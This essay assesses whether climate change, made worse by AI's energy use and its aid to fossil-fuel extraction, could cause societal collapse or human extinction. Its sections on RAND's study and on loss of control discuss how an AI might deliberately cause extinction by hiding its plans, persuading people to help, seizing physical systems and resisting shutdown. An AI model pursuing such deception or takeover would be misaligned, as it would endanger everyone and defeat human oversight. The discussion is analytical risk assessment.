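The ice sheets hold enough water to change every coastline, but they would release it slowly. If Greenland's ice melted in a thousand years, the fastest case in the table, it would raise the sea by about 70 centimetres a century. Hundreds of millions of people would have to move, and low-lying island states could disappear, but most of the world's land lies far above any possible sea level.

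Tipping systems could endanger people more directly by adding to global warming. The Amazon's trees hold carbon equivalent to roughly 500 billion tonnes of CO2. If the whole forest burned or rotted, it would add about 0.2°C of warming, at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Frozen soils hold much more, equivalent to about 5,500 billion tonnes. Releasing all of it would add about 2.5°C, or more if part came out as methane, but would take centuries. The Global Systems Institute has medium confidence that permafrost has no single global tipping point, on land or under the sea. Adding both amounts of warming to the 2.8°C expected by 2100 gives 5.5°C, still below the level at which Sherwood and Huber expected lethal humid heat to occur regularly.

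That sum leaves out the effects of clouds and of the darker surfaces exposed when ice melts. Kemp describes a basic model that Tapio Schneider and colleagues published in 2019. In it, low cloud decks over the subtropical oceans abruptly break up at about 1,200 parts per million of CO2, nearly three times today's level, and this adds about 8°C to the earlier warming. At the best estimate of climate sensitivity, that concentration would already bring more than 6°C of warming, so the total would be around 14°C. Heat and humidity would then make most inhabited regions deadly at times.

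This is the most worrying of the physical possibilities, though how worrying it is depends largely on future emissions. CO2 is rising by about three parts per million a year and would take more than 250 years to reach 1,200 at that rate, but the highest emissions scenarios get close by 2100. Kemp notes that cheap renewable energy has made those scenarios increasingly unlikely, though he also cites a study that estimated a more than 35% chance that emissions would exceed them if economic growth is fast. The cloud result comes from a simplified simulation. The Global Systems Institute has medium confidence that tropical clouds and circulation don't tip, but these cloud decks lie mostly over subtropical seas. Even 14°C of warming would probably leave survivable land near the poles and in the mountains, but with a much smaller population to face any later disaster.

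Tipping points also affect each other. The institute assessed more than 20 such interactions and found that most make further tipping more likely, with the AMOC involved in nearly half. Global Tipping Points concludes that mass deaths, forced displacement and severe economic losses become likely if climate change goes unchecked. Those outcomes would be a global catastrophe, perhaps a long one, but not human extinction.

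### Kemp's objection to the question

Kemp and Beard both object to asking whether climate change is an existential risk. Kemp's chapter goes further and argues that Ord's reasoning is circular. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what its potential is. Kemp replies that nobody can reduce the risks to a potential that nobody has yet defined.

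Kemp thinks the best-known philosophers on the subject answered an easier question than the one they posed. Ord estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change after concluding that warming would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The philosopher William MacAskill concluded that warming would not end large-scale farming and found it hard to see how warming could directly cause civilization to collapse. In Kemp's view, neither finding settles whether climate change could help to kill everyone, since people can die out on a planet that remains habitable.

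He instead proposes a chain of causes, which he illustrates with an invented future. In 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because the climate proved more sensitive than expected and partly because machine learning raised demand for power. After a huge hurricane hits New York, NATO sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying angers other states and causes unrest in societies already full of AI-made disinformation. A nuclear war follows and disables the cooling system. The few billion survivors then face 4.5°C of warming within decades, new diseases from displaced wildlife and an engineered smallpox virus from an abandoned laboratory. They cannot rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and the last person dies in New Zealand.

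Kemp calls the story speculative. It requires warming to speed up, because at today's rate the world would reach only about 2.7°C by 2075. It also requires a failure at every later stage. AI makes two of the links worse but is not essential to either. The story shows how a climate disaster could contribute to extinction without making the planet uninhabitable, and how other causes, in this case nuclear war and a pathogen, might account for much of the killing. As in his work with Beard, Kemp holds that a more cooperative society might have survived.

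Kemp's criticism is strongest against claims that climate change is safe because some land will stay habitable. He goes too far in suggesting that it is futile to ask about the danger of climate change in isolation. Whether warming alone could kill everyone is a well-defined question, and the physical evidence suggests it could not at any temperature now expected this century. Kemp favours the more pessimistic view of the writer Mark Lynas, who thinks 5 to 6°C could lead to extinction, partly because rapid warming accompanied past mass extinctions. One study that Kemp cites puts the threshold for a mass extinction at 5.2°C. But a mass extinction is the loss of a large share of species, and humans are unusually adaptable and live in almost every climate on Earth. Past mass extinctions are therefore better evidence that warming could damage food webs than that it could kill every human.

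### RAND's test of whether AI could do it deliberately

An AI system that wanted people dead might also try to warm the planet deliberately. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this possibility in a May 2025 study. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes several of the study's conclusions.

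The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any tool to kill them all. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to. They counted only total extinction, so a collapse that spared a few thousand people would not qualify, since Vermeer thinks that number could eventually revive the species.

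Vermeer's team studied nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer argues, the blasts could not reach everyone, there would be less smoke than the ash from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all usable farmland. Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and to cause extinction an attacker would have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was likely to succeed but did not rule it out.

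The team concluded that AI would not cause extinction if it only sped up ordinary warming, because people would move to whatever habitable places remained, at the poles if necessary. But it also concluded that an actor could deliberately heat the Earth until no habitable place was left by releasing enough of the gases that have a far stronger warming effect than CO2. The Sociable quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear what AI would contribute, since a determined human group might attempt the same thing.

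The difference between these two conclusions matters for any argument that links AI and climate change. Deliberate warming would be an attack on humanity through the climate, and it would work much the same way whether the world had already warmed by 1°C or 3°C. The possibility of such an attack is almost no evidence about the effects of data centres or economic growth. Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, so they exclude the kind of harm that AI's electricity use causes.

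RAND's team thought an AI could cause human extinction in any of the scenarios only if it had that goal, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and could keep running with no humans to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without meaning to. Even so, he opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

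The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because a scenario can be frightening and still leave too much doubt to refute it, as the pathogen scenario did. The results are less reassuring than the hypothesis sounds, since the team could not exclude one of its three scenarios and described another as a real extinction threat. According to The Sociable, the team also warned that a society reduced by one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next, so extinction could follow even if a viable population survived at first. Ordinary warming could contribute by leaving survivors with less food and fewer places to live.

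### Whether losing control makes extinction easier

Critics of RAND's study say it measured the wrong thing, because an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. They argue that conquerors usually win by breaking resistance. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after German bombs killed roughly 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI with that kind of control could use whatever weapons or forced labour it liked, with no deadline. On this view, the threshold for extinction is loss of control, which takes far less violence than killing every human directly.

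The reply is right about the sequence. Survival in RAND's pathogen scenario depends on people in remote places isolating themselves, and an AI that already ruled the world could search for them for decades. RAND's conclusion about ordinary warming also assumes that people could move to cooler regions and build shelter and farms there. People controlled by a hostile or indifferent AI might not be free to do so. Much milder warming could then become deadly, though the loss of freedom would be the decisive cause.

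But the reply shows only that extinction would be easier for an AI that had already taken over. It doesn't show that a takeover is likely, which is as hard to judge as RAND's original question. The AI would also still need extinction as a goal, unless it caused extinction as a side effect of something else. Germany wanted the Netherlands intact and depended on Dutch officials, railways and workers to occupy it. An AI that still relied on people to run power stations would similarly have a reason to keep them alive, so RAND's requirement that it survive without human maintainers would still apply.

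The evidence on AI takeover is also changing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. The safety report assessed the systems of February, whereas the critics' argument concerns future systems that could act over decades.

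## Whether climate stress could bring down societies

Societies could collapse even if the planet stays habitable, and most accounts of how warming might cause this involve food shortages. In these accounts, heat and drought damage harvests in several countries in the same year, governments ban grain exports, prices rise, and people in poorer importing countries go hungry. Some people migrate or take up arms, weak governments lose control, and the damage spreads to neighbours and trading partners. AI might make several of these steps worse, but how much that matters depends on how strong the steps are without it. The evidence is strongest for harvest losses, weaker for war, and weakest for state failure and its spread around the world.

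### Poor harvests in several regions at once

A few very productive regions, called breadbaskets, supply most of the world's staple crops. Those in the United States, Argentina, Europe, Russia and Ukraine, China, India, Australia, Indonesia and Brazil grew 56% of the world's wheat, 56% of its maize, 73% of its soybeans and 38% of its rice in 2012, according to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*. In most years a good harvest in one breadbasket makes up for a poor one elsewhere, but this doesn't happen when several have poor harvests in the same year.

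Researchers use "crop failure" to describe losses much smaller than a whole harvest. *Land–atmosphere feedbacks contribute to crop failure in global rainfed breadbaskets* covers 75 breadbaskets from 1983 to 2015 and counts a failure in any year when the yield, adjusted for improvements in technology, falls in the lowest quarter. In those years, wheat yields averaged about 15% below normal and rice yields about 7% below, although some breadbaskets lost up to half their crop in a single year.

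The most alarming projection comes from a 2018 study, led by Michelle Tigchelaar, of the four largest maize exporters. At 2°C of global warming, there is a 7% chance each year that all four will lose more than a tenth of their crop. At 4°C the chance is 86%. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the worst that climate change could do, repeats these figures. It gives the four regions' share of maize production as 87%, but that must be their share of exports, because the much longer list of breadbaskets above accounts for only 56% of production.

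A 7% yearly chance makes such a loss about as likely as not within ten years. The 86% figure is less useful for understanding sudden shocks, because a loss that comes nearly every year amounts to a lasting fall in yields, which farmers and buyers can prepare for by changing crops or suppliers. The projection also assumes that plant breeders don't make maize more tolerant of heat.

In *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) used many runs of climate models, which makes rare events visible, to track soil moisture where maize grows. They estimate that if emissions follow a middle path, there is a 52% chance of at least one drought between 2026 and 2099 that covers a record-shattering share of the world's maize land. Estimates from individual models range from 32% to 80%. Moderately bad regional droughts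 can add up to such an event if they happen at the same time. Most of the risk comes from long-term drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States, and without such trends the chance would be seven to eleven times lower.

Spread evenly over 74 years, a 52% chance is about 1% a year. Li and colleagues measured dry soil, so their result doesn't show how much food would be lost. Older records also suggest that the most extreme case, dangerous weather in every maize breadbasket at once, is rare. Its yearly chance rose from 0.8% to 1.1% in data from 1961 to 2016, according to *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*.

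These estimates may be too low. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* argues that climate models may underestimate how often certain patterns of the jet stream, the band of fast winds high in the atmosphere, bring extreme weather to several farming regions at once. Many other estimates extrapolate from past weather and so leave out unprecedented heat and drought, which *Potential for surprising heat and drought events in wheat-producing regions* examines for the United States and China. Models also differ widely on how much drought breadbaskets would have in a world 2°C warmer, so *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* compares the 8% of models with the most severe results to the 8% with the mildest. On the other hand, extra CO2 helps some crops grow, but scientists are unsure by how much.

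### From a poor harvest to hunger

Government responses can turn a modest harvest loss into a severe shortage for importing countries. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 70 million and exports 30 million. If drought cuts the harvest by 10% and the government keeps domestic supply at 70 million tonnes, exports fall by a third, to 20 million. If the government bans exports, importers lose all 30 million tonnes, and other exporters may impose bans too for fear of running short.

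The world stores roughly 30% of a year's grain consumption, so one harvest 10% below normal would not empty the stores, though China holds a large part of the grain and might not sell it. Export restrictions and low stocks make price swings worse. According to *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, weather damage to harvests contributed to a spike in food prices and to famine in Africa in 2008. *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points* explains that aid agencies buy food in the same markets, so their budgets buy less when more people need help.

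Sceptics reply that yields are rising faster than warming is likely to cut them. Estimates of the direct damage to major crops typically go up to about 20% at 5°C of warming, while forecasts of yield growth by 2050 run from 25% to 150%. Even the lowest forecast would cancel the damage (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), though it would leave nothing extra for a larger population. This is a good argument against a permanent world shortage, but a weaker one against a sudden shortage, because a single year's harvest can fall well below the average.

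Famine usually occurs where people cannot buy food or aid cannot reach them. The 2011 drought affected Somalia, Kenya and Ethiopia, but famine broke out only in Somalia, where about a quarter of a million people died. *A systems analysis of structures, dynamics, archetypes of the Somalia famine, 2011–2012* maps six feedback loops that deepened the crisis, through which crop failure, livestock deaths, conflict and displacement worsened one another, and four that eased it, including food aid, cash transfers and money from relatives abroad. Fighting, poor governance and restrictions on aid often blocked the loops that eased the crisis, and these political causes were responsible for much of the death toll.

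### Migration and armed conflict

*Re-framing the threat of global warming* (Richards, Lupton and Allwood, 2021) reviewed about 3,000 publications for evidence that climate change harms modern societies through its effects on food. Only 41 met the review's criteria, of which 9 covered starvation, 20 conflict and 12 emigration. Scientists know how little food a person can survive on, but the review found no established level of hunger at which people emigrate or fight. The emigration studies mostly rely on interviews and surveys, and it is hard to separate climate from jobs, family and politics in a person's reasons for moving.

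*Climate Endgame* estimates that by around 2070, some 2 billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C, if emissions are high and the population grows as in a pessimistic scenario. Today 30 million people live in such places, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The heat might give people a reason to move, but nobody knows how many would leave. The estimate is based on 2.8°C of warming, which UNEP now projects for 2100 under current policies, so the heat would probably arrive about thirty years later than estimated.

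The best evidence on war comes from expert elicitation, in which researchers interview specialists at length and record their judgements as probabilities. Mach, Kraan and colleagues used this method in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019) because published studies contradicted one another. They chose 11 of the most experienced and highly cited scholars, including some who had published opposite conclusions. They interviewed each scholar for six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days.

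The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. Of 16 possible causes, they ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent war as particularly influential. They ranked climate low and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause. On average, they thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They gave a 13% probability that it would do so in a world 2°C warmer and 26% in one 4°C warmer, though individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. The estimates for warmer worlds assume that societies stay at today's level of development, so they would be too high for a richer world and too low for one already in decline.

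In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme objects that the study is ambiguous about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The objection is fair, because the 3–20% range includes the effects of droughts that would have happened without any emissions. The range therefore overstates how much warming has contributed so far. The forecasts for 2°C and 4°C are less open to this criticism, because they concern additional warming.

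Mach and colleagues also studied only conflict within countries. Many such wars kill thousands or hundreds of thousands of people, but a global catastrophe would more plausibly involve war between nuclear-armed states, and the study's estimates don't directly apply to that kind of war.

Later research broadly agrees with the experts. According to *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, most experts and studies now accept that climate change increases the risk of violence, mainly in places already prone to it, but is usually not the most important cause. The review describes four pathways to violence: economic shocks, agricultural decline, competition for natural resources, and migration. Scarcity doesn't always lead to violence, though, and Mach and colleagues note that it can also push people to share resources fairly or leave would-be fighters too busy finding food.

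Syria's civil war shows how hard it is to attribute a war to the weather. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization* describes the hypothesis that heatwaves damaged crops, which displaced people within the country and so contributed to the war that began in 2011. Other researchers dispute how much the weather mattered, because Syria also had a repressive government and uprisings were spreading in neighbouring countries. The review argues that a heatwave could bring down a civilization only in combination with social causes.

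### State failure and its spread

Kemp and colleagues compared their map of extreme heat with the Fragile States Index, which rates how unstable each country is, and found that many of the hottest places are already badly governed. They also marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, because if a state with either failed, it would endanger people far beyond its borders. But the index measured fragility in 2021, and a country can change a great deal in fifty years, as South Korea has since the 1950s, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world.

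Richards and colleagues turned their 41 studies into a causal loop diagram, a chart of variables joined by arrows. They first drew a diagram for each study, with about 950 variables and 1,150 links in all, and then merged similar items until 39 variables and 105 links remained. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Thicker arrows mark links supported by more studies. In one path, drought reduces the harvest, a smaller harvest raises prices, and higher prices cause hunger. Hunger then leads to conflict, which disrupts farming and causes more hunger.

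The finished diagram contains 32,000 feedback loops, but that number doesn't show that societies are unstable. Any dense network has many loops, including ones that calm a crisis, and the diagram doesn't show how strong each loop is or how fast it works. Where studies disagreed about a link, Richards and colleagues used the version with the most support, which hides some of the dispute over conflict. Two-thirds of the studies covered particular countries or regions, mostly in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, so they provide little evidence about how rich grain exporters would cope.

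The diagram is also least informative about collapse itself. Richards and colleagues used starvation, conflict deaths and emigration as proxies for collapse and left the breakdown of institutions to later work. They found no empirical study linking any of these proxies to a societal collapse, because no modern society has collapsed as ancient ones did. This gap is much larger than the disagreement about the exact effect of drought on war.

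Beard and Kemp give a more theoretical account of how one failure could cause another. They use the term "global systems death spirals" for reinforcing loops between threats, an idea from a framework they published with five colleagues in 2021. Researchers using the framework look first at the state of the whole natural world instead of temperature alone, then at the systems that keep people alive and how failure could spread between them, and finally at why governments might fail to respond. Beard, Kemp and their colleagues proposed that a change threatens humanity only if it is too profound, fast or complex for people to adapt to, or if it undermines their efforts to adapt.

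In their example of a death spiral, damage to soils and pollinating insects reduces harvests, shortages cause conflict, and conflict makes governments less able to protect nature or trade food. A government that loses its grain imports might clear forest to plant crops, which would further damage soils and disrupt rainfall. The danger depends on how much damage each round causes compared with the one before. If a 10% fall in food supply caused conflict that cut supply by another 5%, and each later cut was half the previous one, the total fall would approach 20% and stop. If each cut were as large as the one before, supply would keep falling. Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality. The framework's creators offered the spiral as an illustration, and they knew of no rigorous study of how climate change affects the risk of nuclear war.

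Kemp and colleagues think a global failure would probably begin in one region and spread, and they cite the 2007–2008 financial crisis as a case of failures spreading across countries and systems. Richards and colleagues add that trade lets a country with a poor harvest buy food but leaves importers vulnerable if exporters stop selling. The financial crisis spread quickly, but governments survived it almost everywhere. Somalia is evidence against collapse spreading. It had no effective national government for most of the two decades after 1991, and its neighbours did not collapse, even though refugees, weapons and piracy crossed its borders. This is only partly reassuring, because a failing grain exporter or nuclear power would do far more damage than Somalia did.

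### The dispute over *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to fear a global climate catastrophe. Climate change contributed to the collapse of earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as war or epidemics. It could strain societies in so many ways that several systems fail together, and it could leave people unable to recover from another disaster. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change and proposed that researchers test models of the world economy against standard disaster scenarios.

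Part of their case is that researchers neglect the subject. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie challenged this in a letter published two months later, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that worst cases deserve study but argued that extreme scenarios already get too much attention. The highest-emissions scenarios account for about half of the scenario mentions in the climate-impact sections of recent IPCC reports, although many researchers now consider them implausible. They also objected to the scenario behind the 2070 heat map, which assumes heavy reliance on coal and no climate policy.

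In the scenario Burgess and colleagues preferred, warming very probably reaches 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100. Economists estimate the damage from that much warming at about 2% to 15% of world output. Income per person in most countries would still more than double, even on pessimistic assumptions about growth. If a country's income would have doubled without climate damage, a 15% loss would leave it 70% richer than today (2 × 0.85 = 1.7).

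They also warned that fear of disaster can itself cause harm. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. The Sri Lankan case supports both sides, since it also shows how quickly a food shock can destabilise a country.

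In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accept that emissions as high as those in the extreme scenarios look unlikely. They argue that the same temperatures could still occur if the climate proves more sensitive than expected or if emissions continue for longer. Their main point is that Burgess and colleagues equate a hot scenario with a catastrophic one. They list five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts on people, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. Moderate warming could therefore end in disaster if a society is fragile or reacts badly.

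They illustrate this with a calculation in which each of the five layers has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, so the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049). This assumes that a disaster in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five had to go wrong independently, the chance would be one in ten billion. The real answer lies somewhere in between, because high emissions alone don't kill people and a fragile society may never face a severe shock. The 99% figure is also an assumption, so the calculation shows only that small risks can add up and is not an estimate of the actual risk.

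Each side is partly right. Burgess and colleagues have the stronger argument about emissions, and UNEP's current projection of 2.8°C falls in the middle of their preferred range. But a paper that assumes 4°C of warming may study only the yield of one crop, so a count of scenarios doesn't show that researchers have studied collapse. The economic estimates don't settle the question either, because farming produces only about 4% of world output. A severe loss of food could look small in those estimates even while millions of people starved.

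Other replies were friendlier. Ilan Kelman pointed to older research on disasters that *Climate Endgame* had left out. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, agreed that this history was rich but said that few of those works considered human extinction. Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, supported the call for more study. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, went further, calling global climate collapse this century "a non-negligible risk", a phrase that could mean one chance in a thousand or one in ten.

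### After a collapse

Some evidence comes from past collapses that researchers partly attribute to drought or other natural climate change. Richards and colleagues list several, including the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia in the 22nd century BCE, the Classic Maya cities between the 8th and 10th centuries CE, and Angkor and the Norse settlements in Greenland in the 15th century. Nobody has worked out how often climate was the deciding cause, rather than war, inequality or misuse of the land. Historians also have more reason to study a drought that preceded a collapse than one that a society survived, so the list probably makes societies look more fragile than they were.

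None of these collapses came close to ending humanity. The Maya cities emptied, but millions of Maya people live in Mexico and Central America today. The Norse disappeared from Greenland, but Inuit communities survived there and Norse people lived on in Iceland and Norway. Each disaster was regional, and people elsewhere still had food, seeds and knowledge. If the whole world economy collapsed, no region would be unaffected, which is the main reason to doubt that history is a safe guide. Kemp and colleagues add that farming and large states appeared only in the stable climate of the past 12,000 years, and that population density has peaked in a narrow range of climates, with average temperatures of about 13°C.

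Even a catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would probably not cause extinction, because it would leave more than 800 million people, about as many as lived in 1750, before industrialisation. Extinction would take a second disaster, and a warmer world would leave the survivors more exposed to one. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that is manageable in normal times but becomes dangerous after another catastrophe.

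Permanent loss without extinction is harder to judge. One reason to expect recovery is that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, without books, metal tools or domesticated seeds to start from. Even if survivors took another 12,000 years to rebuild industry, the collapse would not be permanent, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. But survivors would lack easily reached fossil fuels, as in Kemp's invented future. They might rebuild industry another way, for example with hydropower and charcoal, though no society has ever industrialised without cheap fossil fuel.

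The climate after a collapse would also affect recovery. If industry stopped, so would most CO2 emissions, the main cause of further warming. Temperatures would still rise in the short term, because the aerosols that now offset 0.96 watts per square metre of forcing would wash out of the air within weeks. If human methane emissions also stopped, the 0.57 watts that they add would fade over a few decades. At 0.8°C per watt per square metre, the difference would add about 0.3°C of warming. Survivors would have to farm in a hotter climate, but probably one that was no longer changing as fast.

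That would not hold if the world had come to depend on spraying reflective particles to keep cool, as it does in Kemp's story. If the spraying stopped, the planet would warm rapidly. Beard and Kemp call this "termination shock" and regard it as the technology's greatest problem. They think spraying would probably lower the risk in an average future but make the worst futures worse.

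## How much AI adds to or takes from global warming

AI could make any of these failures more likely by warming the planet, and its most direct effect on the climate comes from the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), the usual source for these figures, reports in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres used 416 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total.

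These totals cover everything data centres do, including email, online banking and video streaming. The IEA projects that electricity use by centres that specialise in AI will more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Their use rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. According to Dodds, a journalist at The Independent, the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI's electricity use caused between 33 and 80 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025. De Vries-Gao called the estimate very uncertain because AI companies disclose so little.

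### From electricity to degrees

An average grid emits roughly 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so the 485 TWh that data centres use in a year produces about 0.22 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, that warms the planet by about 0.0001°C. Global CO2 emissions cause about 190 times as much warming each year.

The grid figure agrees with the IEA's estimates. The IEA's 2025 chapter *AI and climate change* attributes about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year to data centres, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. Dividing that by the 2024 electricity total gives 0.43 tonnes per MWh. The estimate leaves out emissions from backup generators, making chips and constructing buildings.

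The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that the IEA's central case projects data centres will use about 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to grow by almost 80% over the decade, to about 320 million tonnes, which implies a cleaner grid that emits about 0.34 tonnes per MWh. The table shows how much the estimate changes under other assumptions.

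| Year and assumption | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 per MWh (tonnes) | CO2 (billion tonnes) | Warming from one year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 416 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00008°C |
| 2025 | 485 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.0001°C |
| 2030, grids get cleaner as the IEA expects | 945 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.00014°C |
| 2030, grids as in 2024 | 945 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.00018°C |
| 2030, coal supplies all the growth since 2025 | 945 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.0003°C |
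| 2035, rapid AI adoption | 1,637 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.0002°C |

The 2030 electricity figure is fairly solid, because shortages limit how fast companies can build. Through 2027, factories can supply enough of the fast memory that specialised AI chips need for only about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year, and new gas turbines can take five years to arrive. The IEA's range for 2035 is much wider, from 942 to 1,637 TWh. The last row of the table uses the top of that range and an emissions estimate of 500 million tonnes from an article by IEA authors in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia.

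Even decades of high AI use would add little to global warming. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data-centre emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035. If they stayed at that level until 2100, they would total 23 billion tonnes and cause about 0.01°C of warming.

### New gas plants and coal plants that stay open

Averages can hide the effect of new demand, because the extra electricity for a new data centre comes from whichever power stations increase their output to meet it. In the United States, these are often gas plants. The IEA expects gas-fired generation for data centres to more than double to around 340 TWh worldwide by 2030, while renewables reach 360 TWh and nuclear nearly 120 TWh. Coal, mostly in China, would still supply about 20% of data centres' electricity, or roughly 200 TWh.

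A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh and a coal plant about 1 tonne. At those rates, gas plants supplying data centres would emit about 136 million tonnes in 2030 and coal plants about 200 million, although coal would produce much less of the power. The total is close to the 320 million tonnes implied by the IEA's growth rate.

Gas could grow faster than this. Companies plan more than 100 GW of gas plants on data-centre sites, mostly in the United States, because a connection to the public grid can take years. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of that to be supplying data centres by 2030. If companies built all 100 GW and ran it continuously, it would generate 876 TWh a year. On-site turbines are less efficient than large power stations and emit about 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so the plants would emit 0.44 billion tonnes a year and add about 0.008°C of warming over a forty-year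 life. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add somewhat to this.

Some American utilities have also postponed closing coal plants, partly because they expect data centres to need the power. A 1 GW coal plant that runs half the time emits about 4.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If 100 GW of coal plants, more than half the American fleet, closed ten years late, they would emit an extra 4.4 billion tonnes and warm the planet by 0.002°C. The net addition would be smaller, because gas plants would have supplied some of the replacement power. People who live near the coal plants would breathe the soot for another decade, which is a stronger argument against the delay than the added warming.

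Technology companies reply that they buy large amounts of clean power, and the IEA reports that their contracts for renewable electricity now equal almost half of data centres' consumption. But a contract lowers emissions only if it leads to a wind or solar farm that would not otherwise exist. Despite such contracts, Microsoft's emissions rose by 25% in 2025, as Day reported in *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (2026).

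### Cheaper oil and gas

AI also helps companies find oil and gas, drill more accurately and get more out of old fields. Will and Holly Alpine, who left Microsoft and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, led a study of this effect with researchers from Purdue University, published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. The magazine Grist reports that they took the productivity gains oil and gas companies had claimed for AI tools and fed them into a model of the whole economy, covering extraction, refining and power generation. The model also included gains from AI for renewable energy companies.

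The Alpines found that the fossil fuel gains were larger. The campaign group Public Citizen puts the net effect at an extra 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 1.2 to 4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024. This is several times what data centres emit. It supports Holly Alpine's complaint in Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) that most assessments leave out the fossil fuel gains.

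The high estimate would add 0.0008°C a year. It depends on companies' reports of their own gains, which they have reason to exaggerate to investors, and on how much of the saving reaches customers. If AI makes a barrel cheaper to produce and the producer keeps the difference as profit, nobody burns more oil. If the pump price falls by 3% and drivers use 1% more fuel in response, their emissions rise by 1%.

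Lower extraction costs matter more than larger reserves. The IEA has estimated that AI could increase oil and gas reserves by 5%, but companies already know of far more fossil fuel than the world can burn while staying below 2°C. How much of it stays in the ground will depend on climate policy and the price of alternatives, and cheaper extraction makes it harder for either to limit production. Campaigners argue that AI "reinforces incumbent fossil systems rather than displacing them" if governments leave it to the market, as Alpine puts it in the Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*. The study offers some support for that claim, though campaigners led it and other researchers have yet to test its assumptions.

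### Rebound and faster growth

Greater efficiency encourages extra use. This rebound can cancel part of the energy saved or, in the Jevons paradox that Lent cites, more than all of it. AI's own electricity use is an unusually clear example. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 because people asked for more tasks and much more energy-intensive ones. If simple AI text queries replaced all ordinary internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video, or having an AI system work through a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

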